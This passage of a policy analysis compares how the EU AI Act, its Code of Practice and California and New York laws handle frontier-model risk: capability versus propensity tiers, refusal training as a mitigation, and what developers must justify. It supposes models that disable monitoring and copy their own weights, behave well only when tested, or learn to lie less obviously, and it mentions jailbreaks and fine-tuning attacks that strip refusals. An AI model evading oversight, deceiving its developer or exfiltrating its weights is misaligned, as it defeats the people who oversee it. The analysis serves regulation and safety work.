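A large developer's framework must also cover catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, "including risks resulting from a frontier model circumventing oversight mechanisms". A model that employees use to write code or run experiments may have access to the developer's own systems. The developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer chooses the alternative schedule and communicates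 it in writing, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. Both laws restrict which officials can see the summaries and exempt them from public records requests. Only New York's law expressly lets its office share them with other government bodies.

The internal-use duty is the closest either law comes to requiring an assessment of propensity. But a developer could base its conclusion on any ground, such as that the model can't circumvent oversight, that it shows no sign of trying, or that monitoring would catch it. Neither law requires the developer to identify which ground it is relying on.

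### A model that could evade control but hasn't tried

Suppose two hypothetical models have identical capabilities. Both can disable a monitoring program and copy their own weights to another server when testers instruct them to. The developer then gives each model 2,000 realistic tasks that would be easier with the monitor disabled, without suggesting that the model disable it. The first model never tries to, while the second tries in 30 tasks (1.5%).

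| Provision | Does it distinguish the two models? |
|---|---|
| AI Act, classification | No, because their capabilities are the same |
| Code, systemic risk tiers | Only if the signatory has chosen to include propensity in its tiers |
| Code, decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Yes, because the signatory must consider what its risk analysis found |
| Code, Model Report | Yes, though perhaps only in a high-level description |
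| State laws, capability thresholds | No |
| State laws, definition of catastrophic risk | In principle, because the second model is more likely to cause harm |
| State laws, critical safety incident | Only if the second model deceives its developer outside a test for that behavior and shows a materially higher risk |
| State laws, internal-use duty | Probably, but it depends on how the developer assesses the risk |

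Under the Code, a signatory that defined its tiers by capability alone would put the two models in the same tier. Their difference would appear in the signatory's estimates of the probability of harm, which it would have to take into account in deciding whether the risk was acceptable. The estimates would reflect that difference only if somebody had run the 2,000 tasks.

The California and New York laws give a model little formal credit for a clean behavioral record. If the model has a capability that crosses the developer's threshold, the framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations based on that result. But the developer writes the framework, so it could decide in advance to allow lighter safeguards for models with clean records.

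The first model's record of no attempts in 2,000 tasks is also weaker evidence than it looks. If its true rate were 0.15%, it would still have about a 5% chance of making no attempts in that many tasks. The developer therefore can't confidently rule out a rate that high, which would mean around 1,500 attempts in a million tasks. Even this calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble real ones and that the model behaves the same way in both.

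### Should risk tiers have to include propensity?

The Code allows signatories to include propensities in their tiers. One argument for requiring them to do so is that tiers are meant to represent levels of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that capability assessments focus on what models can do and don't directly measure the risk they pose. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) argues that assessing how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. Capability tiers will also distinguish between models less well once most advanced models have reached them.

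The available research suggests that a model's capability score is a poor guide for regulators to its propensity for unsafe behavior. *PropensityBench* (2025) gave models tasks to complete with tools, some of them harmful, and put the models under pressure to see whether they would use the harmful tools. It found that general capability was largely separate from the propensity for unsafe behavior, and concluded that audits limited to capability are inadequate.

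*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) proposes a formal way to measure models' tendencies. It extends item response theory, a method from educational testing that predicts success by comparing a person's ability with a question's difficulty. One question offers a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 or a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest average payoff, at $15, but a very cautious model would take the $10. Among systems with similar capabilities, differences in tendencies predicted differences in task performance. The study shows that mild traits such as risk aversion and introversion can be measured, but not that the method works for power-seeking or deception.

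The main objection is that evaluators can't yet measure the dangerous tendencies reliably. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of eight properties relevant to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of them independently rated how well each study measured the property, how much of the property it covered, and whether its findings would carry over to real use. No study did well on the last criterion. The review rated the evidence for strategic deception, the property with the most studies, as only "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk.

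The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so later models may behave differently. It also selected studies partly for their influence, which it suggests favored striking positive results. Its finding about real use is harder to dismiss, because it suggests that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically enough. For example, a developer can't let a model escape to find out whether it would.

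Developers' own testing of propensities is limited too. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, describes propensities as challenging to measure and reports a single test, which checked the model's honesty by looking for outputs that contradict what it has learned.

Models that recognise tests and behave well only during them make this worse, and fine-tuning, the usual remedy in capability tests, doesn't transfer. It can reveal a hidden ability, but in a propensity test it may change the tendency being tested. It is unclear how common the problem is. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on situational awareness, which includes a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, as "weakly implausible". They added that, of all their results, this one depended most on how it was measured. Stricter scoring would have made it "highly implausible", and more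 generous scoring could have made it "weakly plausible".

Testers also have to decide how much pressure to put on a model. The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation of propensities as well as capabilities, but almost any model will misbehave under enough pressure, and beyond some point the result reflects the pressure more than the model. *PropensityBench* describes its approach as a stress test rather than a jailbreak, because its models face competing priorities, not attempts to trick them. The distinction is sensible, but a developer that wanted a low rate of misbehavior could choose low-pressure situations and still meet the Code's requirement that tiers be measurable.

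Regulators could instead focus on the model's setting. Uuk and colleagues describe a 2025 paper by Stix and colleagues that analysed the model's permissions, affordances and deployment context because researchers poorly understand the role of capabilities and propensities. A regulator can check whether a model has access to its own weights far more easily than it can check whether the model would try to copy them.

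A tier's effect depends on how it combines the two kinds of evidence. Suppose a developer defined a tier as "can disable monitoring and tries to in more than 1% of tests". The first invented model would fall below it, and might not be subject to safeguards because it behaved well in tests, even though the tests can't fully establish that it behaves well. This rule would be weaker than one based on capability alone. A better design would put both models in a tier for being able to disable monitoring, and move the second to a higher tier, with stricter safeguards, because it has tried. Unreliable tests would then do less damage, since a false impression of good behavior couldn't lower a model's tier.

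There is a good case for a requirement of this kind for loss of control, but a weak one for weapons, where a user's intentions matter more than the model's propensities. The change to the Code would also be modest. Signatories already have to describe propensities in the Model Report and consider what they find, so they would mainly need to run the tests and decide beforehand what result would move a model up a tier.

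## Mitigations in the legal texts, and the case of trained refusals

A developer that finds a dangerous capability or tendency in its model may still release the model if it reduces the risk enough. The AI Act requires providers to mitigate systemic risk but does not specify how. The Code gives examples of mitigations and a standard for their robustness, while California and New York use the word "mitigations" without defining it. Refusal training is the hardest measure to classify because it changes how the model itself behaves.

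### Safety mitigations in the Code

The Code's glossary divides mitigations into safety, security and governance. Governance covers duties such as writing a risk framework, reporting to the AI Office and assigning responsibility for risk within the company. A signatory that files a Model Report has therefore implemented a mitigation under the Code, although the report doesn't stop anyone from misusing the model. A safeguard claim needs support from the safety and security groups.

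Measure 5.1 gives eight examples of safety mitigations:

1. Filtering and cleaning the training data.
2. Monitoring and filtering the model's inputs and outputs.
3. Changing the model's behavior, for example by fine-tuning it to refuse certain requests or give unhelpful answers.
4. Opening access in stages, for example to vetted users first, or holding back the weights initially.
5. Giving other people tools to reduce the risk.
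6. Techniques that provide high-assurance, quantitative guarantees about the model's behavior.
7. Techniques for safe ecosystems of AI agents, such as ways to identify models and monitor incidents.
8. Emerging measures, such as making a model's reasoning more transparent or defending against its ability to subvert other safeguards.

The fifth example works outside the developer's product. A developer might, for instance, give software companies a scanner for the kinds of flaws its model can exploit. Signatories don't have to use any particular example, because Measure 5.1 requires only that mitigations be appropriate.

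In the Code's example of data filtering, a signatory addresses a tendency by removing data that could teach the model to write reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer. Developers more often describe filtering as a way to limit capability. For example, *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, describes it as a way to keep models from acquiring dangerous knowledge. A developer that reports "we filtered the training data" could therefore be supporting either a propensity claim or an inability claim.

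The Frontier Model Forum describes two limits of filtering for capability. The same biological knowledge helps a model assist with both vaccines and pathogens, so removing all of it would make the model much less useful. A model may also combine harmless pieces of information into something dangerous that no filter looked for. A recital of the Code encourages signatories to develop more precise methods that would reduce biosecurity risks without unduly weakening beneficial biomedical abilities.

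### Robustness and the release strategy

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" and gives jailbreaking and fine-tuning attacks as examples. In a fine-tuning attack, someone retrains the model until it stops refusing harmful requests, for instance by using examples in which it complies with them.

Signatories must take their release and distribution strategy into account, because it determines which attacks are possible. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers retrain it, attackers have to work mainly through prompts. If it sells fine-tuning as a service, a customer might try to train the refusals away, but the developer can inspect the training examples and keep its filters running. Once the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model in private as many times as they like.

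The Code sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently". Signatories have to decide how much robustness makes the risk acceptable, and Appendix 3.3 requires them to test a mitigation more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it. Their safety margin must also allow for the possibility that someone circumvents or deactivates a mitigation, or that the model subverts it.

The Code does not forbid signatories from publishing the weights of a highly capable model. But if the model can give serious help with a weapon, refusal training would be a poor main safeguard, because the attacks that Measure 5.1 mentions include the one that removes that training. Measure 4.2 lists withdrawing or recalling a model among the responses to unacceptable risk, but neither works well once people have downloaded the weights. Withholding the weights at first gives the developer time to find problems while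 it can still correct them.

### Security mitigations

The AI Act sets separate duties to mitigate systemic risk and to protect the model's cybersecurity, and the Code keeps this division. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, and Commitment 6 covers protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

Under Commitment 6, signatories set a *Security Goal* that specifies which attackers their protections should withstand. It must include outside groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an attack. These groups already have major cyberattack infrastructure but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the signatory expects. Government-backed hackers aren't on the minimum list, but a company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard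 to argue that it doesn't expect them.

Appendix 4 lists protections such as a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, and background checks on staff who could access the weights. Signatories may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives. The Code's definition of insider threats includes AI models, so a signatory must also guard against a model that copies its own weights out of the company. The appendix suggests sandboxes, which isolate the model from other systems. Security mitigations can therefore reduce both the risk of theft and the risk of losing control of a model.

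Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model whose capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model with public weights, presumably because a thief could download something better for free. The Code doesn't explain how to compare a model with a public one when it is weaker overall but better at finding software flaws. On a cautious reading, such a model isn't inferior, and the signatory should still protect it. The exemption covers only security, so signatories still need appropriate safety mitigations.

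The security duty also ends when the signatory publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

### Mitigations in California and New York

Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must describe in their frameworks how they approach three tasks related to mitigations:

- Paragraph (a)(3) covers applying mitigations based on the results of the capability assessment.
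- Paragraph (a)(4) covers reviewing whether the mitigations are adequate, as part of the decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company.
- Paragraph (a)(5) covers using third parties to assess the potential for catastrophic risk and the effectiveness of mitigations.

Section 1421(1)(c) to (e) of the RAISE Act is almost identical. Neither law defines "mitigation". The closest of the sixteen definitions in the New York State Senate's text describes a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate" catastrophic risks. In ordinary usage, "mitigation" would cover all eight of the Code's examples and probably much else.

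Neither law sets a standard like the Code's robustness requirement. The provisions don't mention jailbreaks, fine-tuning attacks or the release strategy, so "adequacy" and "effectiveness" depend largely on what developers write in their frameworks. Large developers must comply with their own frameworks, so the wording matters. A promise of "strong safeguards" gives a regulator little to check, but a regulator could verify a promise not to deploy a model until outside testers had spent 500 hours trying to break its filter.

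The legislatures may well have intended this. The findings in *California SB 53* (2025) state that the aim is more transparency, and that safety will depend in part on developers taking due care in proportion to foreseeable risks. New York's findings are nearly the same.

The third-party provision sets no minimum amount of outside testing either. A developer that rarely used third parties might comply by explaining its approach, but a framework that ruled them out would be hard to reconcile with the text.

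Developers apply mitigations "based on the results" of capability assessments. This order suits a filter added after testing, but it fits the filtering of training data less well, because that happens before the model exists and can only respond to tests of an earlier model or to a forecast. A developer could still reasonably treat data filtering as a mitigation, or as one reason the model lacks the capability, and the laws don't require it to choose.

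Like the Code, both laws cover weight security separately from other mitigations, in California's paragraph (a)(7) and New York's paragraph (g). These paragraphs apply only to "unreleased" weights and don't specify how capable an attacker the security must withstand. Publishing weights appears to count as deployment, since New York's definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. A large developer would therefore have to follow its process for reviewing mitigations before publishing the weights, but neither law expressly requires it to consider whether the mitigations would still work afterward.

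### Two ways to classify a trained refusal

Under the Code, a trained refusal could count as a mitigation or as a propensity, but the text better supports treating it as a mitigation. Measure 5.1 lists fine-tuning a model to refuse as a safety mitigation, and the provisions on evaluator access use a helpful-only model as an example of a version with few mitigations. On this reading, the developer has added a safeguard to a model that may still have the dangerous ability. The developer must then show that the safeguard withstands attackers, and a high refusal rate on ordinary requests would not be enough.

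The second reading also has a basis in the text. Appendix 1.3.2 describes propensities as a model's inclinations or tendencies to exhibit some behaviors, and a model that consistently declines to explain how to make a nerve agent has such a tendency. The ten listed propensities are all faults and don't include refusing, but the list is not exhaustive. Measure 7.1 also treats both the topics a model should refuse and the principles it should follow as parts of how the signatory intends the model to operate.

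Refusal training can also be difficult to separate from the rest of a model's training. A model trained on general principles, such as avoiding serious harm, may refuse dangerous requests as a result. The Frontier Model Forum groups refusing inappropriate requests and keeping appropriate goals during autonomous work under *behavioral alignment*. If all such training is a mitigation, then many claims about a model's good tendencies are also claims about safeguards.

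The choice between the two readings has a limited effect on testing, because the Code's elicitation rules also cover propensities. A signatory that classified refusal as a propensity would still have to test with more than simple requests if its scenario involved a determined attacker.

The classification matters more for risk tiers. Refusal training could keep a capable model below a tier if the signatory adds a propensity to the tier's definition, as Measure 4.1 allows. If the signatory instead defines the tier by capability alone and treats refusals as mitigations, the same model reaches the tier, and the signatory has to explain which safeguards make the risk acceptable.

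Appendix 1.3.3 adds a third entry that bears on refusals, listing "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" among affordances and other sources of risk. The Code doesn't define guardrails, but the word would normally include refusals as well as filters. The entry fits the reading of refusals as mitigations better, since people more naturally speak of removing a safeguard than a tendency.

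The entries are compatible if each describes a different fact. Refusal training is the mitigation, the resulting tendency to refuse is a propensity, and the ease of undoing the training is a separate source of risk. Suppose two models have the same capabilities and both refuse 99% of harmful requests, but an attacker needs an hour of retraining to remove the refusals from the first and a month to remove them from the second. The first model is more dangerous if attackers can retrain it.

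For misuse, regulators should treat trained refusals as mitigations, because a person who wants a weapon has a reason to attack them. Treating refusals as a propensity is more useful for loss of control, where the main concern is whether the model's trained habits hold in situations its training didn't cover. Even there, Samwald and colleagues recognise in their eighth example that a model might subvert its own safeguards.

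### How far the definition of "model" settles the matter

Under the Code's glossary, one model may have many versions, with different tools, fine-tuning or mitigations. In risk assessment and mitigation, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the systemic risk. These include the most advanced versions, their counterparts with limited or no mitigations, and any versions in wide use.

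A signatory therefore cannot assess only the version that refuses, even if it calls the refusals a propensity. For capability, the definition comes close to establishing that the refusals are a mitigation.

The definition does not require signatories to assume that every user has the unprotected version. A helpful-only copy on the developer's servers is dangerous mainly if someone steals it, staff misuse it, or it acts harmfully during internal work. Signatories can still argue that the released version is acceptable because of its safeguards, and the Model Report must compare the risks with and without them.

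Three points remain open. First, the definition of "model" changes for comparisons between models, where it means a single version. A signatory might compare a new model that refuses often with an older one that refuses less. The new model could then score lower on a benchmark despite being more capable. The Code's other conditions for such comparisons should reveal the problem, but a signatory that tested carelessly might miss it.

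Second, a signatory has to decide what counts as a mitigation before it can identify the version with the fewest mitigations. If it treated refusals as part of the model's character, it might switch off the filters and give evaluators a version that still refuses. The Code's reference to helpful-only versions makes this hard to defend if such a version exists. If none exists, the evaluators may have to remove the refusals themselves, through fine-tuning or better prompts.

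Third, some mitigations leave no unprotected version to test. A developer that filtered its training data would have to train another model from scratch to see what an unfiltered one could do, and the Code doesn't expressly require this. The developer could reasonably present the missing knowledge as a lack of capability, provided that its testers had tried to restore it. Data filtering, which the Code lists as a mitigation, would then support an inability claim.

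The California and New York laws have no comparable definition of a model's versions, so developers there can adopt either reading of a trained refusal unless their own frameworks settle the question.

### What survives if the weights become public

The table sorts five common measures by what they mainly change. The last column assumes that anyone can download the weights.

| Measure | What it mainly changes | What remains if the weights are public |
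|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Capability, or propensity if the developer removes examples of bad behavior | The gap in the model's knowledge, until someone supplies the missing material |
| Refusal training | Propensity | Refusals for ordinary users, until someone trains them away |
| Output filters | Deployment | Nothing, unless the person running the model installs a filter |
| Vetted access | Deployment | No technical barrier, though license terms may still forbid some uses |
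| Weight security | Deployment | Nothing to protect in the published version |

Data filtering is the most durable mitigation because the dangerous knowledge was never in the weights. Users can still restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the model or including documents in a prompt, as the Frontier Model Forum notes. They must first find the right material, which may be a serious obstacle for a novice but a minor one for a specialist. Removing knowledge after training, known as *unlearning*, is less dependable because fine-tuning on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back, according to the Forum.

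Refusal training keeps some value after a model is published, because most users won't retrain the model. But one skilled person can remove the refusals and share the altered copy, which others can then use without that skill. A developer that relied on the refusal rate of its original release would overlook this risk.

Output filters and vetted access depend on the developer's control of the service. A company that builds a product on public weights may add its own filter, but an attacker won't. Someone who steals private weights also escapes the developer's control, so weight security supports the other four measures as long as the developer keeps the weights private.

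A developer that publishes a model's weights would usually need to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability, even after serious attempts to restore it. It could also rely partly on tools for defenders, the fifth example in Measure 5.1, because a scanner that helps companies repair software flaws works just as well after the weights are published. Such tools are more useful against cyberattacks than against weapons, because defenders may have no response to a weapon that is as quick as a software update.

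## What the EU rules make a developer justify

The AI Act requires evaluations, mitigation and documents, and the Code also requires signatories to justify their conclusions in detail to the AI Office. Neither requires a developer to state whether it relies on an inability claim, a propensity claim or a safeguard claim. For weapons and cyberattacks, the evidence signatories must supply should show whether they rely on safeguards. It is less likely to show that a developer relies on a model's good behavior, and the public may see very little of this evidence.

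### The wording of the Act

Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the first two duties in Article 55(1). Under point (a), a provider must evaluate its model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Under point (b), it must assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use, including the sources of those risks.

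A provider could do all of this without writing down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Point (b) doesn't specify how far the provider must reduce the risk. "Adversarial testing" also covers two different exercises. Trying to get weapon instructions out of the released product measures its safeguards, while trying the same on a helpful-only version measures capability.

Annex XI lists the technical documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office. According to the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, providers of models with systemic risk must describe their evaluation strategies in detail, including results, criteria, metrics and how they identify limitations. The next item requires them to describe, "where applicable", their adversarial testing measures and "model adaptations, including alignment and fine-tuning".

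Testing provides information about a model, whereas alignment and fine-tuning change it. A provider could complete this item by describing 300 hours of adversarial testing and a round of refusal training, without saying whether the testers found the model incapable or merely unwilling, or whether they tested it before or after the training. The required criteria and metrics should help by showing what each test measured, but the provider still doesn't have to connect the results to a conclusion.

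*Article 55* requires providers that follow neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard to show "alternative adequate means of compliance". The Commission may well expect such a provider, such as Meta, to offer reasoning comparable to a code signatory's, but the Act doesn't specify what form that reasoning must take.

### The argument that the Code requires an answer in effect

The Code doesn't require signatories to name the type of claim either. But there is a good argument that they can't comply without revealing it:

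1. Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable".
2. The same measure requires the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Inability, propensity and safeguard claims fail under different conditions, so the list should indicate which claim the signatory is making.
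3. Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test mitigations as thoroughly as their decision "depends on the effectiveness of specific mitigations". They can't do this without knowing how much the decision depends on each one.
4. Measure 7.3 requires a comparison of the risk with mitigations in place and the risk with the model fully elicited. A large difference means that the mitigations are doing most of the work.
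5. Measure 7.3 also requires a description of every safety mitigation and its limitations.

Each of the five steps works better for some risks than for others. If all five worked perfectly, naming the claim would add little, because the AI Office could work out the claim from the report.

### The justification and its safety margin

The Code doesn't define "detailed". Its recitals allow the level of detail to vary with the risk, and small and mid-sized companies may shorten their reports to reflect their capacity. A signatory might therefore mention all three grounds without committing to any of them, for example by writing that "the model's evaluations, its behavior and our safeguards together keep the risk acceptable".

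That sentence would probably not be enough. Measure 4.1 requires each signatory to explain in its framework how it uses its risk tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this method works. The justification for a particular model should apply that method. Because the tiers concern capability, the signatory would normally have to report whether the model has reached a tier. If it hasn't, the signatory is probably making an inability claim. If it has, the framework must already describe the mitigations that the tier calls for. This reasoning does not hold if the signatory has defined the tier so that safeguards can keep a capable model below it.

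The justification must also give details of the *safety margin*, the allowance that a signatory makes for being wrong. Under Measure 4.1, the margin must take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in three areas:

- The sources of the risk, for example because the model's capabilities improve after the assessment.
- The assessment itself, for example because similar assessments were inaccurate in the past.
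- The effectiveness of mitigations.

A developer that relies on the model's inability to do harm needs a margin mainly for the first two, and one that relies on a filter needs it mainly for the third. None of the Code's examples concerns a model that behaves worse after release than it did in tests, but the margin should cover this too, because propensities count as sources of risk.

The Code doesn't specify how large the margin must be or how to express it. For capability, a developer could lower its threshold. If it considers a model dangerous once the model completes 50% of a set of tasks, it might act at 40% to allow for weak elicitation. For a filter that has held an attacker to a 2% success rate, a margin of a few points would offer little protection, because a single new jailbreak could raise that rate to 35%. A second safeguard that fails in different ways would be a more useful margin,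 as would a test against an attacker stronger than the developer expects.

### The conditions under which the justification fails

The required list of conditions is probably the most revealing part of the report. An entry about better elicitation suggests an inability claim, an entry about a widely shared jailbreak suggests a safeguard claim, and an entry about situations unlike the tests, such as tasks that run for weeks without supervision, suggests a propensity claim.

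If a model can't help with a weapon, a jailbreak doesn't undermine the justification, because there is nothing dangerous to unlock. A signatory that lists jailbreaks as a threat to its justification, even out of caution, therefore concedes that it relies at least partly on refusals or filters.

The list is harder to interpret when a developer has two grounds that are each enough to justify accepting the risk. Suppose a model falls just short of a dangerous capability and also runs behind a strong filter. Neither a better elicitation method nor a broken filter would make the risk unacceptable on its own, but the two together would, so the accurate entry is the combination. The Code's open-ended question lets the developer describe this situation better than a rule requiring one type of claim would.

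Signatories have a reason to write the list carefully, because Measure 7.6 gives the occurrence of a listed condition as an example of grounds for updating the Model Report. Listing remote or irrelevant conditions may therefore create extra work. Leaving out an obvious condition doesn't avoid the duty, because a signatory must update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification.

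### Testing in proportion to reliance

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to consider how far their mitigations work as planned, how far anyone has circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change.

The appendix assumes that signatories know how much they rely on each mitigation, but it doesn't require them to write this down. The AI Office might infer it from the amount of testing, since a developer that spends 2,000 hours attacking its filter probably relies on it. This inference is weak, because a careful developer may test a backup safeguard just as hard. It also fails when the AI Office needs it most, which is when a developer barely tests the filter its whole case depends on, because the small amount of testing makes the filter look unimportant.

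Under Measure 10.1, signatories must keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and mitigation so that they can show the AI Office, on request, how they followed the Code. A developer that never decided how much it relied on a filter would struggle to explain how it chose the depth of its tests.

The rule in Appendix 3.3 also covers only mitigations. Suppose a developer argues that its model has no inclination to evade oversight, and doesn't attribute this to safety training. The general requirements for rigorous evaluation still apply, but the appendix doesn't require more thorough testing when the developer's decision depends on the claim. A developer that credits safety training for the same behavior is describing a mitigation, so it must meet the stricter rule. The Code should treat both developers alike, since a mistake about the model's behavior would be equally serious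 in either case.

### Comparing the risk with and without mitigations

For misuse, the comparison in Measure 7.3 largely shows whether a developer is relying on the model's inability or on safeguards, whatever justification the developer gives. If the risk is low for the fully elicited model both with and without mitigations, the developer is relying on inability. If the risk is high without mitigations and low with them, the developer is relying on safeguards.

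Signatories compare risks rather than test scores, and they may express their estimates qualitatively. A report could therefore rate the risk "critical" with full elicitation and "moderate" with mitigations. The second estimate might combine the effects of refusals, filters, customer checks and weight security, so the AI Office would know that safeguards matter but not how much each one reduces the risk.

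For loss of control, the comparison is harder to interpret. If a developer reports a low risk on both sides, the model may be unable to escape supervision, or it may be able to but show no sign of trying. Full elicitation under the Code covers propensities, so testers should have tried to draw out bad behavior as well as the model's best performance. But you can't tell from a low estimate whether the risk is low because the model lacks the ability or because it showed no sign of trying.

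A drop from high risk before mitigations to low risk after them is also ambiguous. The mitigations might include both training against deception, which changes the model's own tendencies, and a monitoring program, which works from outside the model. The trained model may behave well in familiar situations but badly in new ones even if the monitor still works, and the monitor can break while the model remains well behaved. A developer can report one combined improvement without saying how much came from each.

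The duty to describe each mitigation's limitations reduces this problem because a developer has to consider the training and the monitor separately. Samwald and colleagues' only example of a limitation is that training a model on examples of undesirable behavior may make future instances harder to identify. This limitation matters especially for propensity claims. A developer might train a model not to lie, observe fewer lies and report that the model is honest, although the training may partly have taught it to lie less obviously. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to disclose such a weakness, but not to measure how much it affects the result.

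### Which scores reach the AI Office and the public

The developer in the earlier invented example set its danger threshold at 50% of the weapon-related tasks. If that developer has signed the Code, the AI Office should receive all four of its test scores.

| Score | Why it belongs in the Model Report | What the public summary would need to include |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, no safeguards | It shows what the elicited model can do | A high-level description of the assessment's results |
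| 4%, ordinary requests | Signatories must explain how scores differ between model versions and test settings | Nothing specific |
| 35%, determined attacker | It measures refusals under pressure | Nothing specific |
| 2%, same attacker with filter | The developer relies on it to justify release | A high-level description of the mitigations |

Under Measure 7.3, the report must include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the systemic risks and explain how testers elicited and scored the model. The developer could argue that the 4% is irrelevant because ordinary users aren't the threat. Leaving it out would do little harm if the report included the other three scores. Omitting the 60% would be harmful, and the required comparison with a fully elicited model makes that difficult to justify.

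Signatories must also provide at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These samples could expose a developer that presented the 4% as evidence that the model cannot do the tasks, because a reader at the AI Office would almost certainly see it refusing rather than trying and failing. In the example, the released model refuses at least 56% of the tasks, so the chance that five random samples contain no refusal is at most about 1.6% (0.44⁵).

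Signatories normally give the AI Office the Model Report by the time they release the model, without redactions except those that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided that it submits an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification and the material on changes in the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5), but it need not contain the evaluation results. The AI Office might therefore have the justification for about three weeks before it receives the results.

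Signatories have to tell the public much less. Measure 10.2 requires them to publish a summarised Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary has to include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and mitigations, but needn't include scores, justification or failure conditions. Signatories don't have to publish a summary for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one.

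The developer could satisfy these terms with two sentences stating that the model reached its weapons tier and that refusals and a filter reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A reader would then know that the claim of acceptable risk relies on safeguards. But the developer might instead write that "extensive evaluations and layered safeguards support a finding of low risk", and a reader couldn't distinguish its model from one that scored 20% without any safeguards. The Code has no express rule against publishing the 4% alone, although a summary that gave a different impression from the full report would hardly be fair.

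Developers have good reasons to keep some of this private, because a description of how the attacker reached 35% would help other attackers. Stating only that "our conclusion depends on the filter" seems less likely to help them, since they would discover the filter by using the product. Requiring developers to publish that much would let outside researchers concentrate on the part of the case that matters most.

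### How the AI Office could require a clearer statement

The AI Office might be able to ask for this without amending the Code, because signatories have accepted that they should interpret the safety chapter in accordance with AI Office guidance on the Act. In their statement on the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs of the drafting groups also recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, and continuing guidance from the AI Office on how to comply.

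Guidance could ask signatories to state, for each risk, which findings their decision to release the model depended on. The invented developer would write that it would not have released the model without the filter. A developer with two findings that were each sufficient to justify release could name both. Such guidance would interpret "detailed justification" rather than add a new duty, though a signatory could object that it goes beyond the text. Requiring signatories to publish the statement would be harder, because Measure 10.2 limits what they must publish.

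### Updates and incidents after release

The justification has to remain valid after release. Signatories must update the Model Report if the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one. They must also update it at least every six months for their most capable models on the market, with exceptions such as when nothing relevant about the model has changed.

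Measure 7.5 covers wider developments, including information relevant to how well mitigations work. For example, if a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow, a developer that relies on reading it to catch deception would have to tell the AI Office that this monitoring may be becoming less effective.

After a serious incident, signatories must come closer to identifying which ground failed. For a serious cybersecurity breach, they must send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The final report must include a root cause analysis covering the inputs, the model's outputs and "any failures or circumventions of systemic risk mitigations". A developer therefore has to distinguish what the model did from what its safeguards failed to stop. The same analysis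 would be useful before release, when the developer could still change its decision.

### The Commission's powers and possible fines

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can request information, obtain access to a model, require mitigations, impose fines, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its "first tool of choice", to be followed by formal powers if the dialogues aren't sufficient.

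Access to the model matters most when an inability claim is disputed. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model and every level of access the provider's own employees have. Providers must ensure that no technical constraints materially impede an appropriate evaluation. Evaluators could use this access to check the invented model's 60% figure themselves. The Commission may also order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

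The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage determines the limit for any company with turnover above €500 million. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists four grounds, each of which requires intent or negligence:

- Infringing the relevant provisions of the Act.
- Failing to comply with a request for information, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
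- Failing to comply with a measure that the Commission has requested.
- Failing to give the Commission access to a model for evaluation.

The Code is not part of the Act, so the Commission can't fine a provider for a vague justification alone. It would have to show that the provider had infringed the Act itself, for instance by assessing a risk inadequately. It would then take the provider's commitments under the Code into account when setting the fine. Before imposing a fine, it must share its preliminary findings with the provider and allow at least 21 days for a written response.

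Providers face a clearer risk of a fine for misleading information. If the Commission formally requested the score without safeguards and the invented developer intentionally or negligently supplied only the 4%, the second ground would apply. It is less certain that this ground covers an omission from a Model Report, because the wording on misleading information appears in the same point as the Commission's formal requests. A developer that left out the 60% would break its commitments under the Code but could dispute a fine imposed on this ground.

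### Enforcement up to December 2026

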